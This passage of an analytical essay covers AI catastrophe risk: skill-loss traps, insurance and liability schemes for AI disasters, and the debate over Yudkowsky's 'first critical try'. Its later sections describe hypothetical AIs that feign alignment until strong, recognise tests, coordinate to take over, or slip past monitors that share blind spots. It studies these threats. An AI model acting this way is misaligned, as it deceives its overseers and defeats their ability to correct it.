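where r is twice the speed of relearning divided by how often people reconsider their choice. If people reconsider weekly and relearn over about five weeks, r is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.29. With the stronger attention to earnings that Lambiotte uses in the simulations, it is 0.32.

| Value of AI-assisted work (b) | A population of experts | A population that relies on AI |
|---|---|---|
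| Above 1 | Adopts AI | Stays with AI |
| Between 0.32 and 1 | Keeps working alone | Stays with AI |
| Below 0.32 | Keeps working alone | Returns to working alone |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on the population's history. If b is 0.6, a population that relies on AI earns 0.6 per person, although everyone could earn 1 after retraining. Lambiotte also tested how long a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, must last to trap people. In these simulations, a few people switched at random, and b temporarily rose from 0.6 to 1.2. None of the 20 simulated populations stayed dependent on AI after a 15-week rise, but all of them did after a 17-week rise.

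The speed at which skills fade does not affect the threshold for going back, but faster fading makes it easier to fall into the trap. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so training could make a return easier. In one set of simulations, skill held by people working without AI contributed about three times as much to a return as the same amount held by AI users.

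Lambiotte did not fit the model to real data, so its thresholds and timings aren't forecasts. The people in the model also never look ahead, whereas a real government or employer could see that retraining would leave everyone better off, and could pay for it. The model therefore describes a trap that people can escape if someone still has the resources and authority to organize the retraining.

Escape may be harder if people have also lost the ability to rebuild a skill. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, which grows when people explore and experiment for themselves. A society with little of this capacity rebuilds it slowly, because it lacks mentors and working routines. In Battu's numerical example, capacity ranges from 0 to 1. If it falls below about 0.05, it keeps shrinking even after people stop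 using AI altogether, but above that level it recovers by itself.

This result depends on Battu's assumption that a weak capacity is disproportionately hard to rebuild. Under another assumption Battu mentions, recovery is smooth. The effect also reverses if AI encourages exploration, for example by offering competing hypotheses for the user to test. Even in the bad case, apprenticeships and retraining could lift capacity back above the threshold. Teachers might come from places that had kept the skill, much as Iceland borrowed from countries whose banks were still sound.

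Citizens who had lost political control would have more trouble finding an outside helper, especially if every major state had changed in the same way. Unlike after extinction, people could still be alive and understand exactly what had happened, but they couldn't use what they had learned if they had no means of changing their situation. Many regimes that looked permanent have fallen, which offers some comfort. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that all of those regimes relied on people, and this limited how long they could neglect basic human needs. A state that machines worked for and defended might not have that limit.

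### Can ordinary institutions contain most of the harm?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think talk of final failures is misguided. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new tools and reorganize around them. Courts, regulators and insurers would have time to adjust. People could keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give great power to a machine that takes its instructions absurdly literally, because it would already have failed at less important jobs.

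Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to aim at resilience, so that society is prepared to limit and recover from harms it can't predict. A salesman and a thief can give a model the same request for a persuasive email, so email providers and banks are better placed to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because everyone would then depend on the same few models, and a flaw shared by those models could affect everyone. They favor a variety of models, which would reduce shared faults and give responders more systems to fall back on.

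In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues expect it to become harder to control which AI capabilities people develop and spread, because more developers will be able to build advanced systems. They therefore argue that society should also learn to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. If scammers use AI to imitate a relative's voice, for instance, the police could pursue the gangs, families could agree on a password and banks could refund the victims. Restrictions can still be worthwhile if they give society time to build such defences.

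This approach suits faulty products, damage by agents and most misuse of published weights. The response to the attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for it, since a private company investigated an unfamiliar kind of attack within hours using a tool that anyone could download. The argument from slow adoption is weaker for AI that escapes its owner's control, because such a system could do damage before any customer had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't optimistic about every slow loss either. If AI is a normal technology, they consider rising inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy more important than the sudden catastrophes that others fear.

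Competition can also discourage organizations from staying resilient. A hospital that keeps its radiologists in practice pays for them every year, so a rival that relies entirely on AI will look more efficient until the system fails.

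## Can insurers or governments cover an AI catastrophe?

Insurance spreads a loss among the many people who pay premiums, but it undoes the loss only where money can buy a replacement. An insurer can pay for a new house after a fire, but after a fatal accident it can only support the victim's family. An AI catastrophe might destroy much that money can't replace, and might cost more than anyone could pay. The leading advocates of insuring AI accept that insurance couldn't make up for the very worst catastrophes. They hope that charging developers for the risk in advance would make a catastrophe less likely.

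### Why a developer may not pay for the harm it causes

Liability law encourages companies to be careful by making them pay for the harm they do, but a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the owners expect to lose only $100 million, because bankruptcy caps their loss at $10 billion. A $300 million precaution that removed the danger would therefore benefit society but leave the owners worse off. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil sees this as a central gap in US law, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

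Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines how far the problem applies to today's developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, though he says his employer did not fund the research. He estimates that private insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, but many of the smaller startups would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI might be able to raise the money from investors, who valued it at $300 billion in March 2025 and, according to Reuters, at $852 billion a year later. But its valuation would probably fall after an accident it had to pay for. Even a company that can pay $20 billion may be unable to cover a loss of $200 billion.

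Owners who expect state help have even less reason to be careful, which is the charity hazard Trout warns about. If the owners in the example expect the government to cover $4 billion of their loss, they expect to lose only $60 million. Besides a bailout, a government might contain the damage at its own expense, support the victims, or offer the industry cheap loans and contracts to help it recover. Trout's brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that such help was quite limited there, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services.

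### A government that charges for the risk

If a government will end up paying anyway, it could charge for the protection. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for AI disasters that no private insurer will cover. Governments already insure some large risks, but they tend to price them crudely. For example, the US government used to charge nuclear operators a fee based on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully.

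Trout's scheme would be compulsory for any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. The developer would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters in dollars, and experts would estimate how likely each was. If they thought a run had a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $2 billion. If they thought the chance was 0.01%, it would be $200 million.

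The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. Trout would reward respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The expert earns points for an accurate prediction, and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is

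log(actual share of answers / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric one. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the survey asks whether the risk of some disaster is high or low. Experts who privately think it is high expect 40% of respondents to say so, while those who think it is low expect only 20% to say "high". If everyone else answers honestly, each kind of expert can expect these scores:

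| Expert's real opinion | Score for answering "high" | Score for answering "low" |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| The risk is low | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Trout's scheme rewards respondents for telling the truth about a model's risk, but developers have a reason to lie, since a low estimate would reduce their fees. Trout suggests making the rewards much larger, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, so that understating the risk would lower only its competitors' fees. He would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts, and fine anyone who colluded. Under this scheme, developers could reveal how dangerous they think a model is without revealing how they built it.

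The survey rewards experts for honesty and effort, but nobody can check their estimates against outcomes, as weather forecasters do, because such a catastrophe has never happened. If most experts have the same blind spot, they will honestly agree on the wrong number. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The government would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. Each developer's research helps its rivals, so each is tempted to let the others pay. The formula, called quadratic financing, sets a project's total budget at the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If ten developers each give $1 million, the project receives $100 million, of which the government pays $90 million. If one developer gives $10 million, the government adds nothing. A single backer could therefore gain by posing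 as several, so Trout's plan would need safeguards against such fraud.

### When does insurance make companies more careful?

Insurance creates moral hazard, but insurers also have reasons to prevent accidents. They can inspect a client, charge less for good safety practices or refuse coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if companies already have poor incentives and insurers make enough effort to improve them. Trout cites a US study in which drivers who let insurers monitor them became 30% safer, though safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to make companies less careful, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to reduce accidents. One explanation is that an insurer can learn from small claims, but a single huge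 claim could ruin it, so it has to study the risk beforehand.

In 2024, Trout treated AI developers' inability to pay as the main problem, but the following year he concluded that other pressures on them matter at least as much. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident. Companies are racing for market share, and a rival can copy the results of expensive safety research. One company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation. The company that moves fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger.

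He therefore favours a narrow insurance mandate that would apply to catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies mostly exclude, and leave everyday faults to the market. A single specialized insurer would cover the few largest developers. It would keep more of the benefit from any safety research it paid for, since it would have no competitors to copy the research. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers, so that the developers had a stake in one another's safety. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure.

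The plan for AI is modeled on the US nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up an organization to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer. The insurer now covers only members of that organization and uses the inspections to set premiums. Before the accident, operators already had liability insurance from an investor-owned company. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better. It could equally mean that operators needed a serious accident before they would police one another, and the plan for AI is meant to work without one.

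### Three layers of nuclear cover

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a layered scheme for AI based on nuclear power. The long list of contributors includes people from insurers, universities and AI companies, who do not all endorse every claim. They think private insurers could handle AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but that governments would have to provide most of the cover beyond that. As they describe the nuclear scheme, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after an accident, the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. A loss of $200 billion would break down like this:

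| Who pays | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | 0.25% |
| All nuclear operators together | $13 billion | 6.5% |
| Neither | $186.5 billion | 93% |

The Price-Anderson Act, the law behind the scheme, guarantees less than the paper's description of the government layer suggests. It limits the industry's liability to roughly the sum of the first two layers. If the damage is greater, it requires Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public. The act doesn't set aside money for this or specify an amount. The original act included a government indemnity for commercial reactors, but Congress phased it out over concerns about charity hazard, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. After a $200 billion accident, 93% of the victims' compensation would therefore depend on a future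 vote in Congress.

Congress could afford to cover the $186.5 billion shortfall, which is about 0.6% of a year's US output. But Congress at first rejected the bank rescue program in 2008, and victims of a nuclear accident might have to wait through a similar dispute.

The industry layer could also fall short, because nuclear operators pay into it only after an accident. If AI developers did the same, a catastrophe might scare away their customers and investors, leaving them short of money just when their payments were due. Catastrophe bonds avoid this problem because investors put up the money in advance and lose it if the disaster happens. But investors want a high return for that risk, and such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

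A government commitment could still do a lot of good by preventing panic. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, only $42 billion of it from destroyed property. Insurers then rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies, so airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions of their loans. Planes stayed on the ground and major construction projects stopped until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years in a similar way. This is a rough extrapolation, partly from studies of cyberattacks, but it explains why they want a backstop in place beforehand. In exchange, the government could demand premiums, better security and more openness from developers.

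### Where cover stops working

Even a willing government can't pay an unlimited amount. It borrows against future taxes, and a catastrophe that wrecks the economy also reduces those taxes. Ireland's guarantee of its banks strained the state so much that it needed a rescue itself. Private insurers can cover less. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive foreseeable losses in 199 years out of 200, so a disaster expected once in a thousand years may bankrupt an insurer that complies with them.

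Even an insurer or government with enough money may be unable to repair the damage. If a cyberattack destroyed a large share of a country's power transformers, the government could compensate every victim the same day, but manufacturers would still need time to build replacements. Until they did, the payments would mainly affect who got the remaining electricity. Money also couldn't bring back the dead or recall published model weights.

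After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or claim compensation. Trout concedes that governments are as judgment-proof as companies against such risks, and Trout and colleagues say that no institution can insure them. If people survived but permanently lost control of their societies, they might have a valid claim but no court that could enforce it.

### Can developers pay before the catastrophe?

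A fee can change a developer's behaviour even if nobody could collect on the policy. Suppose a developer faces a $2 billion fee for a 0.1% chance of disaster. A $500 million precaution that halved the risk, and therefore the fee, would save the developer $1 billion and leave it $500 million ahead. The saving is the same whether the disaster would cause $2 trillion in property damage or end human life, provided the government puts the same value on both. Trout says that for extinction risks the fee is really a tax on danger. Inspections also work before any disaster, because an insurer that finds a fault can refuse cover until the developer fixes it.

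This is a good answer to the claim that insurance is pointless when nobody would be left to pay. But it doesn't provide an equivalent of a lender of last resort, and it works only to the extent that someone can measure the danger and tell whether the developer has reduced it.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot make companies pay for catastrophes too large to compensate. He proposes charging companies for the danger in advance by letting courts award punitive damages after near misses, which are smaller accidents that a company can pay for and that are associated with the larger danger.

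Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. If there is a 10% chance that the same weakness will first cause a small accident, a court could charge the developer an extra $10 billion after such an accident. The developer would then expect to pay $1 billion, which matches the expected harm. But if the chance of a small accident is only 0.1%, the court would have to charge $1 trillion, which the developer could not pay.

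Near-miss damages are therefore weakest against dangers that give little warning, as Weil admits. He says liability is unlikely to deter companies enough in such cases, and he isn't sure any politically realistic policy would greatly reduce these risks. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a large one less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil responds that the size of the damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. A company would then pay a lot for an accident whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely, and much less for an unrelated one.

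Trout objects to such damages for several reasons. Courts may rule that they violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reliably signal a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and juries would have to guess how strong the connection was. Companies might also conclude that spending on good lawyers is safer than spending on good engineering. The fees Trout proposes depend on guesses too, but those guesses come from many experts, and developers can learn from the fees in advance which risks to reduce.

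Weil's plan would require major legal changes. US law generally makes victims prove negligence and strictly limits punitive damages. Weil would hold AI companies liable even without proof of negligence. According to an announcement of a talk by him (Harvard College, 2026), he would also require them to carry more liability insurance as their models' potentially dangerous capabilities grew.

### Could insurers get the price right?

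The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are sceptical, based on the record of cyber insurance, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarises their findings: insurers have helped clients avoid liability by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information, which can increase the risk of harm. Other companies then can't learn from the failure. Trout accepts that this is the worst way for insurance to fail. He argues that companies would gain less from hiding their mistakes if they were liable whether or not they had been careless. But they might still want to hide evidence that their system had caused the harm.

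Insurers also have little to base a price on. They usually estimate future losses from past claims, but past claims are a poor guide to a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and AI is changing quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. They propose that insurers test each system directly instead of waiting for claims. This should help with faults the tests are designed to find. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price recognized dangers such as nuclear accidents fairly well, but the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic caught them by surprise. He notes that governments and markets didn't foresee these events either.

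Shared faults make the problem worse, as they did for the 1,000 funds that could only fail together. Suppose an insurer's 1,000 clients all depend on the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it costs every client $100 million. On average, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. It could look profitable for decades without having nearly enough money to pay those claims. Something like this could happen, because three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

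Underpriced insurance could be worse than none. Developers would pay less than they should to pass on a dangerous risk, and customers might take the policy as proof that the model was safe.

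## Must the most dangerous AI work on the first try?

If nobody could repair the worst AI failure or pay for it, developers would have to avoid it without ever having seen it happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, has long argued that this need to succeed on the "first critical try" makes advanced AI much harder to build safely than most technologies. Several of his best-known critics accept that there may be such a try, but disagree with him about how well people could prepare for it by working with weaker systems.

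### How the argument developed

The idea that a single machine might determine humanity's future is older than research on AI safety. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded an institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build such a machine safely. His default scenario then was that the first AI able to improve itself would soon have nearly absolute physical power over the world. In 2002 Bostrom rejected trial and error as a way of dealing with existential risks of any kind.

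In *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky (2022) applied that point to AI. He wrote that people have to align AI with their intentions on the first critical try at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure at that level would kill everyone. One example he gave of that level is an AI that could design microscopic machines and pay an unwitting person to combine the ingredients. He granted that people could learn many things from weaker systems beforehand. But nobody would survive a large enough mistake with a stronger system to learn from it, and he thought most of the danger came from this.

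Yudkowsky thought people would find out which alignment ideas worked if they had a century and unlimited retries. For decades, most neural networks passed their signals through a complicated function called a sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers eventually found that a much simpler function, max(x, 0), which just replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. He suspected that alignment also has simple, robust solutions, but that people would reach the first critical try before finding them.

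In May 2026 he returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He complained that people kept misunderstanding him to mean that an AI would win instantly, that nobody could learn anything from earlier systems, or that researchers should get everything right from theory alone. He denied all of this and explained what he did mean with three stories of failure.

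### Two space probes and a line of forts

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Nobody could repair it in person, but the lander's designers had foreseen such problems and built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything from Earth, including a correction.

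Yudkowsky compares the radio link to the wings of an aeroplane, which keep the plane up but don't make it weightless. Once the link failed, the lander was as far out of reach as it had always been. Developers of a dangerous AI might likewise rely on retraining it or switching it off, then lose that ability in the same failure they need to correct. But NASA had planned for the lander to work for only 90 days, and the radio link was useful for years, so a means of repair can be worth having even if it can break.

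The Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, stopped communicating in 1993 after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the spacecraft readied its engine. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't keep it weightless there for eleven months. They knew the relevant physics extremely well and had learned from earlier probes. Yudkowsky says this knowledge brought the mission close to success but wasn't enough to prevent the failure.

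Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood valves and fuel. He also thinks the step from a safe experiment to a superintelligence with real power is much larger than the step from a test chamber to space. After losing the Mars Observer, NASA could at least try again, and in 1996 it launched another Mars orbiter with copies of several of the lost instruments. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the Mars Observer was a single try only for the people who had staked their careers on it, not for humanity.

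His third example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French generals had learned from the First World War, but some of what they learned was wrong for the Second. The forts would have stopped the German armies of the earlier war. French commanders defended the forested Ardennes more lightly because they expected an invader to take at least three days to get through, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, with aircraft protecting their columns, and France fell.

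One commenter on the essay, citing military historians, disputed this account and said France built the forts to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could fight one decisive battle. The forts did that, but the army lost the battle. In this version the French made a different mistake, but they still had no chance to correct it before they were defeated. The Allies were able to drive the Germans out in 1944 and 1945 because Germany hadn't conquered Britain, the Soviet Union or the United States. If an AI defeated every country at once, none would be left to help the others.

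Another commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and it succeeded. A side's odds of succeeding on a single try depend on how hard its task is and how well it has prepared.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The argument becomes easier to judge when its claims are separated:

1. Above some level of capability, an AI failure could be final.
2. Conditions at that level differ from those in any safe test.
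3. Too little of what people learn in safe tests still holds at that level.

The first claim doesn't imply the third. A failure is worse if people can't recover from it, but that doesn't make it more likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, he would not live to learn from his mistake, so the sip is a critical try. He drinks anyway, because poison is extremely unlikely.

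The second claim nearly follows from the first. An experiment that could kill everyone isn't safe, so a safe experiment has to leave out whatever would make the failure final. Yudkowsky thinks this matters a great deal for AI, because a system that reasons well may notice what the experiment leaves out. He compares testing such a system to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. A thief would return the ten dollars and wait for the billion. Similarly, a weak AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win.

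A difference between a test and real use matters only if it changes the result. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes that engineers can test a rocket with a dummy instead of an astronaut because the rocket flies the same way with either. He then asks readers to imagine spacecraft software with a setting that is on in every test and off whenever astronauts are aboard. Many other parts of the program depend on this setting, and the engineers can't read the code. Even from a hundred perfect test flights, they would learn little about how a flight with astronauts would go. An AI that can recognize a test might create the same problem even if no one programmed it to.

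Whether the third claim is true depends on how similar the tests are to the real attempt. Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a complex task that people got right the first time, after practising in conditions that were similar enough. Two months before the landing, the Apollo 10 crew flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Small satellites are another encouraging case. According to a former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay, about half of those launched up to 2009 either never made contact or lost it within days. The failure rate later dropped to around 20%, partly because builders, who still had only one try at each launch, could buy parts that had already worked in space.

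### Is every extinction risk a single try?

Another commenter asked whether the phrase "one shot" adds anything. If it means only that people can't recover from extinction, it applies equally to asteroids, extreme global warming and every other way humanity might die out.

One reply was that a try is critical when making it is likely to prevent further tries. An approaching asteroid instead sets a deadline. With enough warning, people could send a mission to deflect it and, if that failed, send a better one. But if they relied on a shield close to Earth, they would find out whether it worked only when the asteroid arrived, too late to build another. Launching a superintelligence resembles relying on the shield, because a hostile one could stop people from launching anything else.

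Whether an attempt counts as the first is also a matter of degree. Kokotajlo contrasts the first rocket to leave the atmosphere with a space capsule that differs from ten earlier ones only in its crew. He expects powerful AI to be closer to the first rocket, because developers usually combine many changes in a new model and the model may be able to tell when its power is real. He thinks people could make the attempt less of a first by running realistic tests that the AI can't recognize as tests, or less critical by adding safeguards to stop a bad outcome from becoming a catastrophe.

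### Can people learn enough from weaker systems?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered the 2022 list soon after it appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often shifts from this to a different claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot. Researchers can create and study small versions of alignment failures, and test how well they understand what goes on inside a model.

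Yudkowsky had argued that many problems would stay hidden because an AI could pretend to be aligned. Christiano replies that researchers can work on this deception before it becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, he argues, they are doomed whatever the other problems are, but if they succeed, the other problems become visible and they can study those too.

Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, commented in the same discussion that the phrase "first critical try" understates how much people can learn from tries that aren't critical. He expected AIs to attempt deception before they were good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods. In 2024, Carlsmith made the more modest point that people can still learn from failures that don't end everything, such as catching an AI trying to take over, and noted that Yudkowsky acknowledges this.

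All three critics wrote before the 2026 essay and were responding to Yudkowsky's earlier work, though some readers of the essay accused them of attacking a position he doesn't hold. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky does say that people can gather information from weaker systems, but he is very pessimistic about how useful it would be. Christiano's summary exaggerates the list somewhat, but he didn't invent the pessimism.

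The best answer to the critics is that people may learn something without learning enough. One commenter imagined a painter, Alice, who wonders whether she will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent. Her friend Bob objects that she is ignoring the money that selling paintings brings in. Alice already knows about that money and wants to know whether it will cover the rent. An earlier forum post, *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?*, had likewise asked whether the non-critical tries with AI provide enough data.

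This answer corrects a misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that people will learn too little. Several commenters said the real dispute is quantitative. In the discussion of the 2026 essay, Marks agreed that there would be critical tries and described a chance of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability. He thinks work with weaker AIs can reduce that chance substantially. People could study alignment, strengthen the world's defences and have the weaker AIs do useful research. How much this helps would depend on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks said the essay didn't change his view because it didn't address how large these effects are.

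Yudkowsky's historical cases can't settle that either. He chose three failures, and someone else could choose three first attempts that worked. His cases do show that serious people can prepare carefully and still miss what matters. He concludes that competent engineers turn down projects too far beyond their understanding, and that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. That conclusion depends on the third claim, which he defends mainly by arguing that the gap between today's AI and a superintelligence is enormous and that developers barely understand even today's systems.

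Christiano is also worried, but for a different reason. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to. A company may be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force it to solve the problem before it is too late, just as good returns don't force a fund to deal with hidden tail risk. Christiano thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but only somewhat harder scientifically.

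### Does gradual progress make the last step safe?

Christiano expects AI to improve gradually. He argues that before an AI can invent a weapon that would defeat humanity, other AIs will have done slightly less impressive things. An AI could not easily hide its abilities, because developers keep training models to do impressive things, and training would weed out those that held back. Developers can also keep training a system as its intelligence grows, so their methods never have to work across one huge jump from a weak AI to a strong one.

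Yudkowsky replies that a gradual process can still move too fast to correct. German battalions crossed the French border one after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between the first and the second. Another commenter compared the discussion about AI to the fear that the first atomic bombs might ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of a certain size might do this, exploding one a tenth as large and then one a fifth as large doesn't make the full-sized bomb any safer. The smaller explosions would help only if they showed how close the air had come to igniting.

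Gradual progress helps when small failures give a measurable warning of large ones. Even in a well-understood field, that warning may be missing. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected, as Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026). The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. A hydrogen device tested two years earlier used a different fuel, so it couldn't have revealed the mistake. The designers could correct their calculations afterwards only because the error, though terrible for those it harmed, didn't kill everyone.

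Gradual progress may also turn one critical try into several. Kokotajlo expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so people could succeed with one generation and fail with its successor. He guesses that a single critical try might have a two-thirds chance of success. If people faced two such tries and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%.

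He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies keep racing one another. His numbers are rough personal judgements, and they leave out the possibility that governments agree to slow the race. The tries may also not be independent, because people who succeed with one generation of AI could learn how to handle the next, or gain an AI that can help.

Many optimists rely on AIs to help with alignment research. Christiano thinks AIs will be able to speed up this research well before they are catastrophically dangerous. He also argues that people could check an AI's proposals, since in almost every field it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with it. But AIs may speed up work on making AI more powerful at least as much. And if people eventually hand alignment research over to AIs they can no longer supervise, that decision could itself be a critical try.

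### Could AI systems keep one another in check?

A single AI might never become strong enough to defeat everyone else, because other AIs could help people stop it. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and thinks people should try to make it true. He points out, however, that a group of AIs might gain the power to take over even if no member could do so alone. He describes four situations that could lead to a takeover, each with its own first critical try:

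| What would be enough for a takeover | How people might avoid getting into this situation |
|---|---|
| One AI acts alone | Keep power spread out and defences strong |
| Several AIs work together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| Several AIs seek power at about the same time without a plan | Harder, because preventing coordination would not be enough |
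| Several AIs seek power over a long period without a plan | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

AIs could act at about the same time without communicating. A war or natural disaster might improve all their chances of success, or one AI's rebellion might encourage others to join. Carlsmith thinks the second and third situations are hard to avoid if people keep deploying more powerful AIs, because defending against a superintelligent hacker, for example, may require another superintelligence.

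Yudkowsky doubts that AIs would keep one another in line. He expects superintelligences to bargain well, and thinks they could all gain more by dividing up the world's resources than by protecting people. He adds that having AIs police one another doesn't remove the critical try, because if that scheme fails, nobody gets to try another. He is right, but a good scheme could still make failure less likely.

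How much protection several safeguards give depends on whether they fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) raise this question about alignment techniques, all of which can fail under some conditions. Suppose that three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same action only once in 1,000 times (0.1³). But if 2% of dangerous actions fall into a blind spot that the monitors share, at least 2% will get past all three, at least 20 times as many as if their mistakes were independent. Monitors with different designs and training might share fewer blind spots than copies of one model, but they could still decide to cooperate.

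An AI that attempts a takeover might also have just one try, with a new plan that it couldn't rehearse against the whole world. This gives people some hope of catching the first AI that tries. But developers could then build another AI that might try again, and people could not recover from even one complete defeat. One commenter feared that a series of clumsy attempts would convince people that rogue AI was harmless, while later AIs learned from those mistakes.

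### What evidence would change people's minds?

In an undated exchange on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky worried about whether people could test such disagreements before a mistake would be critical. Researchers can't safely run the final experiment, but they can find out whether lessons carry over from each generation of AI to the next, and whether their tests would reveal an AI that was only pretending to be safe.

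Yudkowsky expects a dangerous AI to behave well in ordinary tests. If he is right, passing them is weak evidence that an AI is safe. Suppose researchers think an AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be waiting for a chance to seize power. A trustworthy AI passes each test 99% of the time. An AI waiting to seize power recognizes most tests and passes 95% of the time. If test results are independent, ten passes in a row reduce the chance that the AI is waiting to seize power from 50% to about 40%. If such an AI couldn't recognize the tests and passed just half of them, ten passes would reduce that chance to about 0.1%.

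Stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's view would come from methods that find hidden aims without relying on the AI's behaviour. Researchers could secretly train an aim into a model and ask colleagues to discover it by examining its inner workings. It would be a good sign if the same method kept succeeding as models became more capable, or if written predictions about how each new model would behave with more freedom proved correct. Yudkowsky could still object that none of these models had been able to defeat humanity, but he would have to explain why a method that had worked through many large changes should fail at the next one.

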